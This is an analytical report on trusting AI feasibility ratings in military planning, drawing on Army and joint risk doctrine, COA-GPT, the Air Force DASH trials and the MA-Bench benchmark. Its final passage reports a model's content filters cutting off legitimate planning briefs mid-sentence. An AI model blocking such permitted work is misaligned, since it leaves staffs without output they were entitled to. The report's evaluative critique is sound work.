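# Whether AI feasibility assessments can be trusted when commanders decide what risk to accept

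## Feasibility, risk acceptance and the AI tools that assess plans

Military staffs prepare an operation by drafting several candidate plans, called courses of action, checking whether each can work, and comparing them so that a commander can choose one. A feasibility assessment is the judgment that a force can, or probably can, carry out a course of action with the troops, time, space and supplies it has. Officers have traditionally made that judgment themselves, from experience, planning tables and wargames. Some staffs now have software that both drafts and assesses courses of action, usually with a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to instructions. The commander must still decide whether to proceed despite the risk that remains after precautions, a decision called risk acceptance. A favourable rating from the software can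 strongly influence that decision.

### How a staff develops and tests courses of action

A US Army staff with enough time follows the military decision-making process. After receiving a mission, the staff identifies the tasks it implies, the limits on the force, and which supposed facts are assumptions. It then develops several courses of action and wargames them, which often means officers talking through move and countermove over a map. The staff compares the results against agreed criteria, the commander approves one course of action, and the staff turns it into orders. Other armed forces work in much the same way. Under Sri Lanka Navy planning doctrine, for instance, planners play each friendly course of action against selected enemy ones to find its weaknesses, risks and shortfalls.

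Wargaming takes time, so planners first discard candidates that are not valid. US joint doctrine, which governs operations involving more than one service, has five tests:

- Adequate, or "suitable" in some texts: the plan would accomplish the mission within the commander's guidance.
- Feasible: the force can accomplish the mission within the limits of time, space and resources.
- Acceptable: the advantage gained justifies the cost and the risk.
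- Distinguishable: the plan differs significantly from the other candidates.
- Complete: the plan covers who does what, where, when, why and how.

A plan can be feasible but not acceptable. Suppose a battalion has to reopen the road to a town that enemy troops have cut off. It has the vehicles, fuel and ammunition to attack directly over the only bridge, and the staff expects it to reach the town by nightfall but lose about a third of the force. The town has food for a week, and engineers could open a ford upstream in two days, which would let the battalion cross with far fewer losses. The bridge attack is feasible, but few commanders would call it acceptable when the ford is available. Even if software correctly rated the attack 90% likely to reach the town, the commander would still be right to reject it.

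### From hazard to risk acceptance

The U.S. Army's *Risk Management* (ATP 5-19, 2021) sets out five steps for dealing with the dangers in a plan: identify the hazards, assess them, develop controls and make risk decisions, implement the controls, and supervise and evaluate. A hazard is a condition, such as enemy action or an icy road, that could injure people, damage equipment or degrade the mission. A control is an action that removes a hazard or reduces its risk.

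In the second step, planners estimate the probability and severity of a harmful event separately, then read the risk level off a matrix.

| Severity | Frequent | Likely | Occasional | Seldom | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Extremely high | Extremely high | High | High | Medium |
| Critical | Extremely high | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Moderate | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
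| Negligible | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Staffs that show these levels as colours normally use black for extremely high, red for high, yellow or amber for medium and green for low.

The U.S. Army uses probability words differently from everyday English. It calls an event "frequent" if it will happen given about 500 exposures to the hazard without proper controls, and "likely" if it will happen at some point in about 1,000. The three lower levels have only verbal descriptions. If "likely" is read as a rate of one in a thousand, the event has a 0.1% chance of happening on any single exposure and about a 63% chance of happening at least once in a thousand independent exposures. Interpreting the word therefore requires knowing how many exposures the operation involves. A language model that has learned from ordinary English may well use "likely" to mean a probability nearer to 70%.

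The matrix is also coarse. In the bridge attack, suppose the hazard is enemy artillery within range of the bridge. If the guns stop the crossing, the mission fails, and complete mission failure is catastrophic by definition. The staff rates the event "occasional", which makes the risk high. It then adds smoke and fire against the enemy guns as controls and lowers the probability to "seldom", but the risk is still high. Only "unlikely" would bring it down to medium, and the catastrophic row has no low cell. A plan can therefore improve without changing colour. It can also move from red to amber because of a small change of opinion near a boundary.

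Residual risk is the level of risk that remains after controls, and the commander's decision rests on it. The estimate holds only if the troops implement the controls, so an assessment that counts on smoke is no longer valid if the smoke does not arrive. A mission's overall residual risk can never be lower than that of its worst hazard, and it may be higher. The U.S. Army allows a commander to judge a mission medium risk even when every hazard in it is low. If five independent hazards each have a 10% chance of defeating a plan, for example, the plan has about a 59% chance of surviving them all. Software that checks hazards one by one and reports the worst of them will miss this combined risk.

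Who may accept the result depends on the risk tolerance, the level of risk that the responsible commander is willing to accept. Subordinates who cannot bring a risk within that tolerance must pass the decision up to the next level of command. The U.S. Army requires the approver to have both the authority to decide and the resources to put the controls in place. Command policy and Army or local regulations set which ranks or posts may accept each level of risk. The assessed risk level therefore both informs the decision and determines who makes it. Suppose a brigade's policy lets battalion commanders accept medium risk and reserves high risk for the brigade commander. If software reports medium risk where a careful staff would have reported high, the brigade commander may never hear of the plan.

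In the fifth step, units check whether the residual risk levels on the worksheet were correct and whether the controls had the effects that planners predicted. The U.S. Army tells units to keep a copy of the standard worksheet, DD Form 2977, with the records of the after action review. Evaluators could later test an AI tool's ratings against such records. According to the manual, competence, operational experience and lessons learned outweigh "any set of alphanumeric codes".

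### The joint method

Higher headquarters need to compare risks across regions and years as well as within one operation, so the Joint Staff, the services and the combatant commands (the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or for a function) share a manual. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Risk Analysis Methodology* (2023) was in force until a new edition, CJCSM 3105.01C, replaced it in July 2026. The 2023 edition had four pillars. Problem framing established what valued thing was at risk, and risk assessment identified the threats to it and their probability and consequence. In risk judgment, a decision maker considered how much risk there was and how much was tolerable. Risk management was the choice to accept, avoid, mitigate or transfer the risk.

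That edition went beyond the Army's matrix in several ways that bear directly on an AI tool's rating. The assessor had to work with a named risk owner, the person ultimately responsible for managing the risk, and the two agreed on the criteria and assumptions before the assessment began. They had to place the risk in a period of time, for example the next three years. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also asked for clear and quantifiable definitions of probability, and let assessors state separately how confident they were, based on the strength of the information, the assumptions underneath it and the gaps in it. Without a statement of confidence, a commander looking at a slide can't tell an 80% based on fresh reconnaissance from an 80% based on a guess about enemy morale.

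The joint and Army risk scales do not match. The joint levels in 2023 were low, moderate, significant and high, while the Army's are low, medium, high and extremely high. "High" is the top level on the joint scale but the second-highest on the Army's. On the joint scale, "likely" was a range of probability that the event would occur, with no reference to a thousand exposures. A staff officer or commander who reviews an AI assessment before the decision cannot interpret it without knowing which scale the software uses.

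### What the software puts in front of a reviewer

An AI tool can give the reviewer its assessment as a pass or fail, a colour or risk level, a percentage, or a written argument. A pass or fail is the easiest to act on but leaves out the most information. If the software passes every plan with a better than even chance of success, the reviewer can't tell a plan with a 51% chance from one with a 99% chance. A colour or risk level keeps slightly more information but has the boundary problems of the risk matrix. A percentage can be compared with results if someone has defined success. A written argument gives the reviewer reasons to examine but no number to check, and fluent prose can make a weak plan look sound.

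The best documented of these tools is *COA-GPT*, a research system from the US Army's research laboratory (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024). It uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models for a planning task in a military version of the computer game StarCraft II. The user supplies the mission, the terrain and a list of friendly and enemy units, and can add an image of the map. The prompt, the standing text that instructs the model, contains short extracts from military doctrine on forms of manoeuvre and on offensive and defensive tasks. Within seconds the model returns a named plan, a description of its strategy and one command for every friendly unit. The reviewer sees the plan as a diagram with a summary, asks for changes in ordinary language, and approves a final version.

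The feasibility assessment is part of the description, where the prompt requires the model to explain why its plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable. The prompt defines each term much as joint doctrine does. It doesn't ask the model to explain why the plan is complete, although it does require a command for every unit. The model is therefore arguing for a plan it has just written. The template doesn't let it answer that the plan is not feasible, so the presence of the argument is no evidence of whether the plan would work.

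The system runs the plan in the game only after the human approves it. It does so several times and reports a score, friendly losses and enemy losses. The score adds 10 points for each unit that advances over a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed, and subtracts 10 for each friendly unit lost or retreating over a bridge it had crossed. By these rules, a plan that gets ten units across, destroys twelve and loses eight earns 140 points, and so does one that gets eight across, destroys ten and loses four. A commander who cares about acceptability would see a large difference between them, because the first loses twice as many units. The mission is to seize an objective on the far side of the river, but the scoring rules that Goecks and Waytowich list include no points for seizing it.

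The score also can't be read as a chance of success. A simulated result is only a proxy for a real outcome, and this simulation tests plans against a narrow range of enemy behavior. Enemy ground forces go to fixed defensive positions at the crossings and fire on whatever comes into range, while enemy aircraft fly a set patrol. Goecks and Waytowich ran each plan ten times, but the game is mostly deterministic, with chance entering mainly through weapon speed, so the ten runs of a plan are nearly identical. They attribute the spread in their results to differences between plans. Ten successes would be little evidence that a plan would work against an enemy who defended from different positions. Goecks and Waytowich name a more realistic opponent as future work.

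Much less is public about the systems meant for working headquarters. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced Thunderforge in March 2025. Scale AI, an AI data and software company, leads the project, with the defence firm Anduril and Microsoft as partners. The first intended users were two combatant commands, Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, and the planned uses included drafting courses of action and wargaming them with AI. The announcement included no rating scale or scoring method. The Pentagon launched a broader project, Agent Network, in June 2026. The department's January 2026 AI strategy described it as a project to develop AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision, for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to the execution of attacks. That description does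 not specify whether planners would receive a colour, a percentage or a written assessment. An officer who has to rely on either system should ask its supplier how it produces ratings, and in particular whether they are based on a simulation, a comparison with past plans or only the language model's own text.

### Two questions about any rating

Numerical ratings can be judged on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. A tool is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 80% of the plans it rates 80% likely to work do work. If its average stated chance of success is above the actual success rate, the tool is overconfident by the difference. A tool discriminates well if it gives higher scores to plans that work than to plans that fail, whatever the absolute level of the scores. Suppose 70% of comparable plans succeed (the base rate).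 A tool that rates every plan at 70% is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so it cannot help a commander choose between two courses of action. Another tool might rank the plans correctly but score each one 20 points too high. It would help the commander choose the better plan but mislead them about whether that plan was worth the risk.

The reviewer can also trust the machine too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, either by following wrong advice or by missing a danger that the machine did not flag. In the bridge example, an officer might see a green rating and not check whether the bridge can carry the battalion's heaviest vehicles. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is right or more reliable than the alternative. An officer who once saw the software make a foolish mistake might ignore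 its correct warning that the fuel will run out.

Judging whether to rely on a rating therefore requires knowing whether the score is right and whether the reviewer uses it well. Evaluators can check the scores by comparing a record of ratings with what happened to the plans, or with the best available substitute for those outcomes. To learn how well reviewers use the scores, evaluators need to watch them work on a set of cases where the tool is sometimes wrong and count how often they notice the errors.

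## Turning a feasibility score into a claim that can be checked

Evaluators can check a rating only if some result would count against it. Suppose the software rates the bridge attack "feasible, 85%", and the battalion reaches the town two days late with half its vehicles. Supporters of the tool could call that a success, while critics could call it a failure. Friedman (2025) notes that the boundary between success and failure in national security is often subjective, which makes it hard to judge whether decision makers were too optimistic. A staff can set the boundary beforehand by specifying the event being predicted, the time limit, the assumptions, and whether the number accounts for the planned precautions.

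### What the 85% refers to

"Feasible" may mean that the battalion can carry out the attack, or that the attack will succeed in reopening the road. The first is usually more likely, because a battalion can cross a bridge on schedule and still fail to open the road beyond it. The chance of success also depends on the time limit. The town has food for a week, and a plan that is unlikely to relieve it by nightfall may be very likely to do so by the sixth day.

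A feasibility score can change greatly depending on its assumptions. Suppose an attack has an 85% chance of success if a bridge is still standing, and a 70% chance that the bridge is standing. If the attack must fail without the bridge, its overall chance of success is 0.85 × 0.70, or about 60%. Both figures are legitimate, but a commander who mistakes the 85% for the overall chance will think the risk of failure is 15% when it is about 40%. The staff should also specify whether the figure assumes smoke and fire against the enemy guns.

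Here is a vague assessment of the kind a tool might produce: "The bridge attack is feasible (85%), provided fire support is available. Risk is moderate." A checkable version is longer:

> There is an 85% chance that by 20:00 on the day of the attack at least 30 of the battalion's 60 vehicles will be in the town and supply trucks will be able to use the road behind them. This assumes that the bridge can carry the heaviest vehicle when the attack begins and that no more than one enemy company defends it. Without smoke and fire against the enemy guns, the chance falls to 60%.

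An officer can now mark the result as a success or a failure after the attack. If the bridge turns out to be down, the case doesn't count for or against the 85%, but the staff should still record it, because a tool whose assumptions fail half the time is of little use to a commander even if it is accurate the rest of the time. The staff also needs a separate forecast of losses, since an attack that loses 30 vehicles could still count as a success under this one. A single failure doesn't refute an 85% forecast, which allows for about one failure in seven, so evaluators need many such records.

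### The "fair chance" of 1961

In early 1961 the CIA was planning to land about a thousand Cuban exiles near Trinidad, on Cuba's south coast, to bring down Fidel Castro's government. The Joint Chiefs of Staff evaluated the plan's feasibility in a memorandum of 3 February. They were favourable about initial military success and concluded that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the evaluation, later said he expected readers to take "a fair chance" as "not too good". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that the Chiefs had agreed among themselves on about 30%, while President Kennedy read the phrase as favourable odds. The paper's source is a 1979 history by Peter Wyden, and Gray was speaking with hindsight. The memorandum contains no figure.

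Even if the Chiefs had given a figure, it would have been unclear which outcome it described. The exiles' mission had three parts: to invade, to hold a beachhead long enough to set up a provisional government and set off uprisings, and to fight on as guerrillas if driven out. In an annex, the Chiefs thought the force should manage the landing and the guerrilla fighting, and gave only the beachhead and uprisings a "fair chance". In their conclusions, they used the same words for "ultimate success". A force that lost its beachhead and escaped to the mountains would have failed if success meant holding the beachhead and setting off uprisings, but partly succeeded if it meant the whole mission.

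The Chiefs' assumptions were just as unsettled. Their favourable judgments depended on surprise, correct estimates of Cuban air defences and light resistance at the beach, and they wrote that ultimate success required a sizeable uprising or substantial follow-on forces. They did not specify whether the "fair chance" allowed for the possibility of no uprising. In the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, a guide to the published documents, the verdict applies only if significant local support developed within two days. If 30% was the chance of success given an uprising, and the chance of an uprising was 50%, the overall chance was closer to 15%.

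Walter Poole's official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for 1961–1964 (2011) recounts that Kennedy eventually heard a numerical estimate on 16 March, when he asked Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, about the operation's chance of success and Burke put it at about 50%. By then the CIA had moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs, a site that the Chiefs rated below Trinidad. Burke's estimate was therefore higher than the 30% Gray remembered for the Trinidad plan, even though the new plan was worse. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, misread the Chiefs' comparison and thought they preferred the new site. General Lyman Lemnitzer, their chairman, later insisted that they had judged only that the force could get ashore if it had surprise and control of the air.

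The exiles had neither. Kennedy cancelled the air strikes planned for dawn on the day of the landing, and militia were present at the beach. Within three days, Castro's forces defeated the roughly 1,400 men who landed and captured nearly all of them. The defeat is still a poor test of the February verdict, which concerned another beach and a plan that included those air strikes. The same problem will arise whenever a commander changes a plan after AI software has rated it, so staffs need to keep the rated version of the plan with the rating.

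### Probability words and numbers

American intelligence agencies now have a standard vocabulary. Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203, ties each term to a range of probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

A score of 85% becomes "very likely" on this scale. A commander who hears only the words knows that the chance of failure is between 5% and 20%, a fourfold difference. Readers may also interpret the words differently from the official ranges. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built vocabularies from evidence of how people understand such terms. Readers understood these better than the lists that the US National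 Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence were using.

Friedman, Baker and their colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when words replace percentages. They used 888,328 percentage forecasts from 1,832 volunteers on 380 questions about world events, in a tournament where every question had to be precise enough for judges to record an outcome. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a wider band and compared Brier scores, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. On the median question, rounding to the ICD 203 bands made the score 0.9% worse, rounding to three bands made it 7.3% worse, and rounding to two made it 22.1% worse. For the top 2% of forecasters, the scores were 1.7%, 54.7% and 141.7% worse, respectively.

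Most forecasters lose little information when they round their estimates to seven well-defined terms. They lose much more with three colours or a pass-fail verdict, and good forecasters lose the most. The study covered political and economic events, on average 76 days ahead, not military plans. If an AI tool has no skill at judging plans, rounding its scores loses nothing, because the extra digits contain no information.

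Stating chances as numbers can also affect how much people support an action. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) gave national security officials short fictional cases, including a hostage rescue in Syria. Some officials read the chances in words and others in percentages, and all rated their support for the action on a seven-point scale. Among 199 officials at Air University, average support for the rescue was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting for more information was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Among 208 at the National War College, who read three cases each, numbers made no significant difference to support overall. In a larger online sample of the public, numbers lowered support by 0.45 points.

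Part of that caution may come from how the researchers converted words into percentages. Some officials read that the rescue was "unlikely" to harm civilians, and others read that it had a 35% chance of doing so. An earlier review, which Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser use elsewhere in their analysis, found that ordinary readers take "unlikely" to mean about 16%. The officials had a scale of the terms in front of them, but those who read percentages may still have pictured a more dangerous mission.

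In a second experiment, the War College officials estimated probabilities themselves on 35 questions about foreign affairs. Those who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose from seven terms, because they gave more extreme answers than their knowledge justified. The gap shrank to 6–8% when the researchers interpreted the terms differently, and it was not statistically significant among the better half of the officials. Numbers seem to make readers of estimates somewhat more careful and weak estimators more overconfident. Neither experiment included a language model.

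Many intelligence professionals object that numbers convey false precision. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance beyond greater conviction. In 2007 the National Intelligence Council defended using words instead of numbers, saying that numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". On this view, a commander who sees 85% will assume that somebody calculated it and will take risks based on a guess.

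The experiments give little support to the fear that percentages encourage risk-taking, since officials who saw them were no more willing to act. The tournament is also a partial answer to Lowenthal, because the forecasters' finer distinctions improved their accuracy. Vague words hide uncertainty without reducing it, as Kennedy found. A staff that is unsure of its number can give a range or say how good its information is.

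The objection is stronger against software. The tournament forecasters' accuracy could be measured because their questions had answers, but a language model can give a plan "87.3%" when nobody has ever compared its figures with results. Reviewers should treat such a number as an untested claim, though it is still more useful than "feasible", which cannot be tested.

### What a risk matrix loses

Many tools and staffs report a colour from a risk matrix instead of a probability. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes 24 problems with these matrices, including range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating, and risk inversion, in which a smaller risk gets a higher rating than a larger one.

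Suppose a staff calls a probability low if it is under 10% and medium if it is from 10% to 50%, and calls a loss of between 10 and 40 vehicles medium. The staff rates a medium loss amber if its probability is medium and green if its probability is low.

| Hazard | Probability | Vehicles lost if it happens | Average loss | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minefield | 11% | 11 | 1.2 | Amber |
| Ambush | 49% | 39 | 19.1 | Amber |
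| Bridge collapse | 9% | 39 | 3.5 | Green |

The ambush and the minefield are in the same cell, although the ambush's average vehicle losses are about 16 times higher. The bridge collapse is green, yet its average loss is nearly three times that of the amber minefield. A commander who relied on the colours would send the engineers to the wrong place.

Errors of this kind become more common when severe hazards are rare and frequent hazards are mild. Eight to Late (2009), a project management blog, reports a finding by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox that a random ranking can then be better than the matrix's. Military hazards often follow this pattern. Vehicle breakdowns happen on most marches and do little harm, while a direct hit on a crowded bridge is rare and does great harm.

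Better matrix design helps only to a limited extent. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix* reports a study in which members of the public using a redesigned matrix correctly answered 11 of 18 questions comparing risks. Krisper would replace matrices with fully quantitative methods. That would be hard for a staff with an hour to plan, and commanders care about more than average loss, since losing 39 vehicles at once may end the mission. But software that has already estimated a probability and a loss to choose a colour can show the reviewer both estimates without extra work, and evaluators can check them later.

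### Plans with many conditions

Most plans need several things to go right. The bridge attack might have ten requirements, such as fuel arriving on time, engineers clearing the approach and radios working, each with a 95% chance of being met. In the vocabulary of ICD 203, each is at least "very likely". If they are independent, the chance of meeting all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. For an 85% chance overall, each would need a chance of about 98.4%.

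Requirements are seldom independent, and the way their failures are related can change the answer considerably even if each one stays at 95%:

| How the failures are related | Chance that all ten requirements are met |
|---|---|
| No two ever fail together | 50% |
| Independent | 60% |
| One shared cause, with a 4% chance, makes all ten fail; other failures are independent | 86% |
| All ten fail together or none does | 95% |

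A storm can stop the fuel trucks, the engineers and the aircraft together. A shared cause like this concentrates the failures in a few bad days and leaves the other days mostly free of them, so the overall chance of success is higher than multiplying the separate chances suggests. Competition for resources can lower it. If the same guns must either lay smoke or fire at the enemy artillery, success at one task makes failure at the other more likely, and the overall chance can fall below 60%. A tool that multiplies ten figures together treats the tasks as independent, and a reviewer should ask what justifies that assumption.

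A sounder method is to estimate each requirement on the assumption that the earlier ones have been met. The hostage case in the 2017 experiments is an example. Analysts gave a 65% chance that the hostages were at the compound, and military officials gave an 80% chance of bringing them out alive if they were there. The chance of a rescue was therefore 52%, but the summary the officials read did not include that figure. Estimates given in words are too imprecise to combine usefully, since "likely" followed by "very likely" could mean anything from 44% to 76% under ICD 203.

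Alternatives raise the chance of getting across only if they are ready in time. If the bridge has a 70% chance of being usable and the engineers have an independent 80% chance of opening the ford, a battalion with a week to cross has a 94% chance of at least one crossing. But the engineers need two days at the ford, so if the attack must reach the town by nightfall, the chance is still 70%.

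## How AI planning tools have done in trials

Most of the public evidence on how well AI planning tools perform comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each sprint, teams of programmers spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for one narrow part of planning, and military operators try the tools in a simulated battle. Most of the operators are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and match them to targets. The Air Force held three sprints in 2025.

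### The first two sprints

In the first sprint, in April 2025, the tools had to suggest how a force could respond to something on the battlefield, such as by striking, rescuing or resupplying it, within limits like the rules of engagement. Four companies and one Air Force team built the tools. American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario without them and then a similar one with them. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official press release, reported that decisions came seven times faster with the tools and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions. The battle managers used the tools only in the second run, so practice may account for some of the speed.

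The officer in charge described the software's errors as "on par with human error" but gave no rate. If he meant that the error rates were equal, the tools produced about three times as many wrong answers as the humans did for somebody to catch.

The second sprint, in July 2025, was about choosing the best available weapon system to destroy a target. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that runs the sprints, gave the results in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. People produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, which made it about 400 times faster per plan. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, put the speed gain at sixteenfold, so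 the two officers were probably measuring different things.

Some of the software's plans would not have worked. General Claude gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor that the software chose for a target under cloud. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) described the errors as subtle, and subtle errors take more expertise to catch than absurd ones. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, said the software was about as accurate as people. Both descriptions can be true, since people working under pressure also produce plans that fail.

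One company's recommendations were about 70% valid, and Ohlund said a single correction to the algorithm would have raised the figure above 90%. One fault therefore caused at least two-thirds of that tool's invalid recommendations. A commander who rejects such a tool's first plan and takes its second as a backup may get the same mistake again.

Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No reviewer can read 300 plans in the middle of a battle, so the result depends on which ones the software ranks highest. The tools ranked their options and often gave reasons, and DefenseScoop reported that this made battle managers more confident. These rankings are the closest thing to a feasibility score in the 2025 sprints. The published accounts contain no figures on whether higher-ranked options were valid more often than lower-ranked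 ones.

### 97% against 48%

In the third sprint, in September 2025, the tools had to produce whole courses of action. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft whose base had been damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Six companies and an Air Force team took part, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of people's plans. People typically took about 19 minutes, while the software took less than a minute.

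The 97% figure is for the best tool, while the 48% figure appears to cover the human crews as a whole. The Air Force gave no rates for the other tools, so outsiders can't compare a typical tool with a typical crew. It also didn't report how many plans the evaluators judged. If they had judged 33 and rejected one, the result would be 97%, but the tool's long-run rate could plausibly be as low as 84%.

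Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* attributed the evaluation to the Air Force, but neither account names the people who judged the plans or the criteria they used. Nobody carried the plans out in the field, so the percentages are best read as judgments that a plan could work. The Air Force has not published details that affect what the percentages mean, such as whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software and whether a plan that needed a small repair counted as viable. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions", a good foundation that people still had to improve. She may have been using a weaker tool, or the evaluators may have passed plans that needed more work.

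The September simulation did not fully include weather, which had led to errors by the software in July. Staff added weather effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A tool could therefore have scored 97% without anyone testing whether it would still choose an infrared weapon under cloud.

Ohlund himself gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution about the comparison:

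- The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training and gave them an hour. Most of the operators knew air operations, and the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare.
- Some operators were junior. One enlisted airman had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare.
- The organisers put the operators under stress on purpose, which had no effect on the software.
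- The operators normally work on classified networks with real performance data. The sprint used unclassified approximations that they had not seen before.
- The company with the best tool had prepared its data with great care, cleaning up every spreadsheet and converting the written guidance into a form its software could use.

People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the people sometimes forgot or misremembered parts. The first four of Ohlund's points probably lowered the human score, and the fifth raised the software's. The human score of 48% is therefore a poor guide to how an experienced staff would do on a familiar mission, such as a battalion's attack over a bridge. The organisers chose mixed operations because the Air Force wants battle managers to run them, so the score may be a fair guide to how today's battle managers would do in those operations. The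 software's 97% applies to well-prepared data. A headquarters that gives the same software raw reports should expect a lower rate, though no one has published how much lower.

Ohlund added that none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's scheme for producing a plan that a force can execute.

In May 2026 the Air Force joined three of these functions, so that one company's tool suggested actions, another's chose the weapons and a third's built the plan. If each tool were right 97% of the time and their errors were independent, the chain would be right about 91% of the time. The published results don't include a rate for the chain. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, described the operators as "expert evaluators" who gave feedback to developers sitting directly behind them.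 This is a good way to improve software, but evaluators who have helped shape a tool are not independent judges of it. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported that analysis was still under way and that the early findings were about speed. A further sprint followed in the summer of 2026. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) gives results on the operators' workload and how well Air Force and Space Force crews worked together.

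### MA-Bench

A plan can look viable and still rest on a poor reading of the situation. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on mission analysis, the step in which a staff works out its tasks, limits, assumptions and risks before it develops any course of action. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, including orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes. Some of the reports in these documents were unconfirmed or contradictory. Each of twenty models had to write a brief of at most 3,000 words on every crisis. The experts also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements. Most were things a sound brief should contain, and the rest were mistakes it should avoid.

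The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across sixteen of the models, briefs met 58% of the requirements whose answer was in a single document, 49% of those that involved combining several facts, and 33% of those that a planner had to infer. Giving five of the models more computation for reasoning made little difference.

The results also varied by part of the brief:

| Part of the brief | Requirements met | Listed mistakes made |
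|---|---|---|
| Required and prohibited actions | 72% | 21% |
| Known facts | 49% | 44% |
| Risk | 46% | 24% |
| Assumptions | 42% | 29% |
| Forces and resources, including feasibility | 41% | 28% |
| Information the commander still needs | 31% | 15% |

The models did best at repeating what their orders required or prohibited. They did much worse on risk, assumptions and resources, which a feasibility assessment depends on. The resources part included whether forces and supplies could move at the required rate.

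About 60% of the failures to meet a requirement were omissions, and fewer than 2% involved incorrect or unsupported content. Those shares come from a keyword search of the grader's explanations, which left 28% unclassified. In one scenario, the documents named seven governments that had offered help. A brief by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cited the relevant paragraph three times but described them only as "willing regional partners". An officer checking the citations would have found nothing wrong, and a staff using the brief wouldn't have known which governments to call. Another brief by the same model on the same crisis named all seven.

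Omissions are a particular problem for feasibility scores, because a hazard missing from a tool's analysis cannot lower the score and leaves no false statement for a reviewer to notice. Checking the written argument line by line is therefore not enough. Someone also has to list the hazards independently and compare that list with the tool's.

The models also treated uncertain reports as fact. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues included this mistake among the traps they set, but do not give a separate rate for it. When a trap was plain from a single document, the models fell into it 35% of the time. In the known-facts part of the brief, they made the listed mistakes 44% of the time. Suppose a scout reports, without confirmation, that the bridge can carry the battalion's heaviest vehicle. A tool that records this as a fact will leave it out of the assumptions, and the reviewer will see "85%" without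 the condition it depends on.

A language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, graded the briefs against the requirements without seeing the documents. To check its grading, the researchers had the model and four qualified planners grade the same 190 items. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.42 for the four planners and 0.41 with the model added as a fifth grader. The planners split two against two on 26 items. On the other 164, the model agreed with the majority 78% of the time.

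The model therefore grades about as consistently as another planner would, but the planners agreed only moderately with each other. Agreement was weakest on the mistakes. For the most serious kind, the model matched the planners' majority on 64% of 22 items, with a two-grader kappa of 0.21. The researchers attributed this to the confusing way those items were scored, and they corrected the wording of thirteen before the main test. The mistake rates in the table are still less certain than the rates for requirements met.

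A bigger gap is that no human staff took the test. The planners graded briefs but wrote none, because a human-written brief takes a team a week or more. The 62% therefore doesn't show whether the best model is better or worse than a competent staff. A human team might also have missed many items, since the 3,000-word limit leaves about 27 words for each item a brief should contain. Removing the limit raised the average model's score by about 0.1 on a second scale, which weights items by importance, subtracts points for mistakes and gives a perfect brief 1. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 0.51 to 0.70.

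In another kind of failure, content filters cut off nine of the fifty briefs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 mid-sentence, including every brief on one of the ten crises. A headquarters that relies on a commercial model needs to find out before an operation whether the model will complete the tasks it is given.

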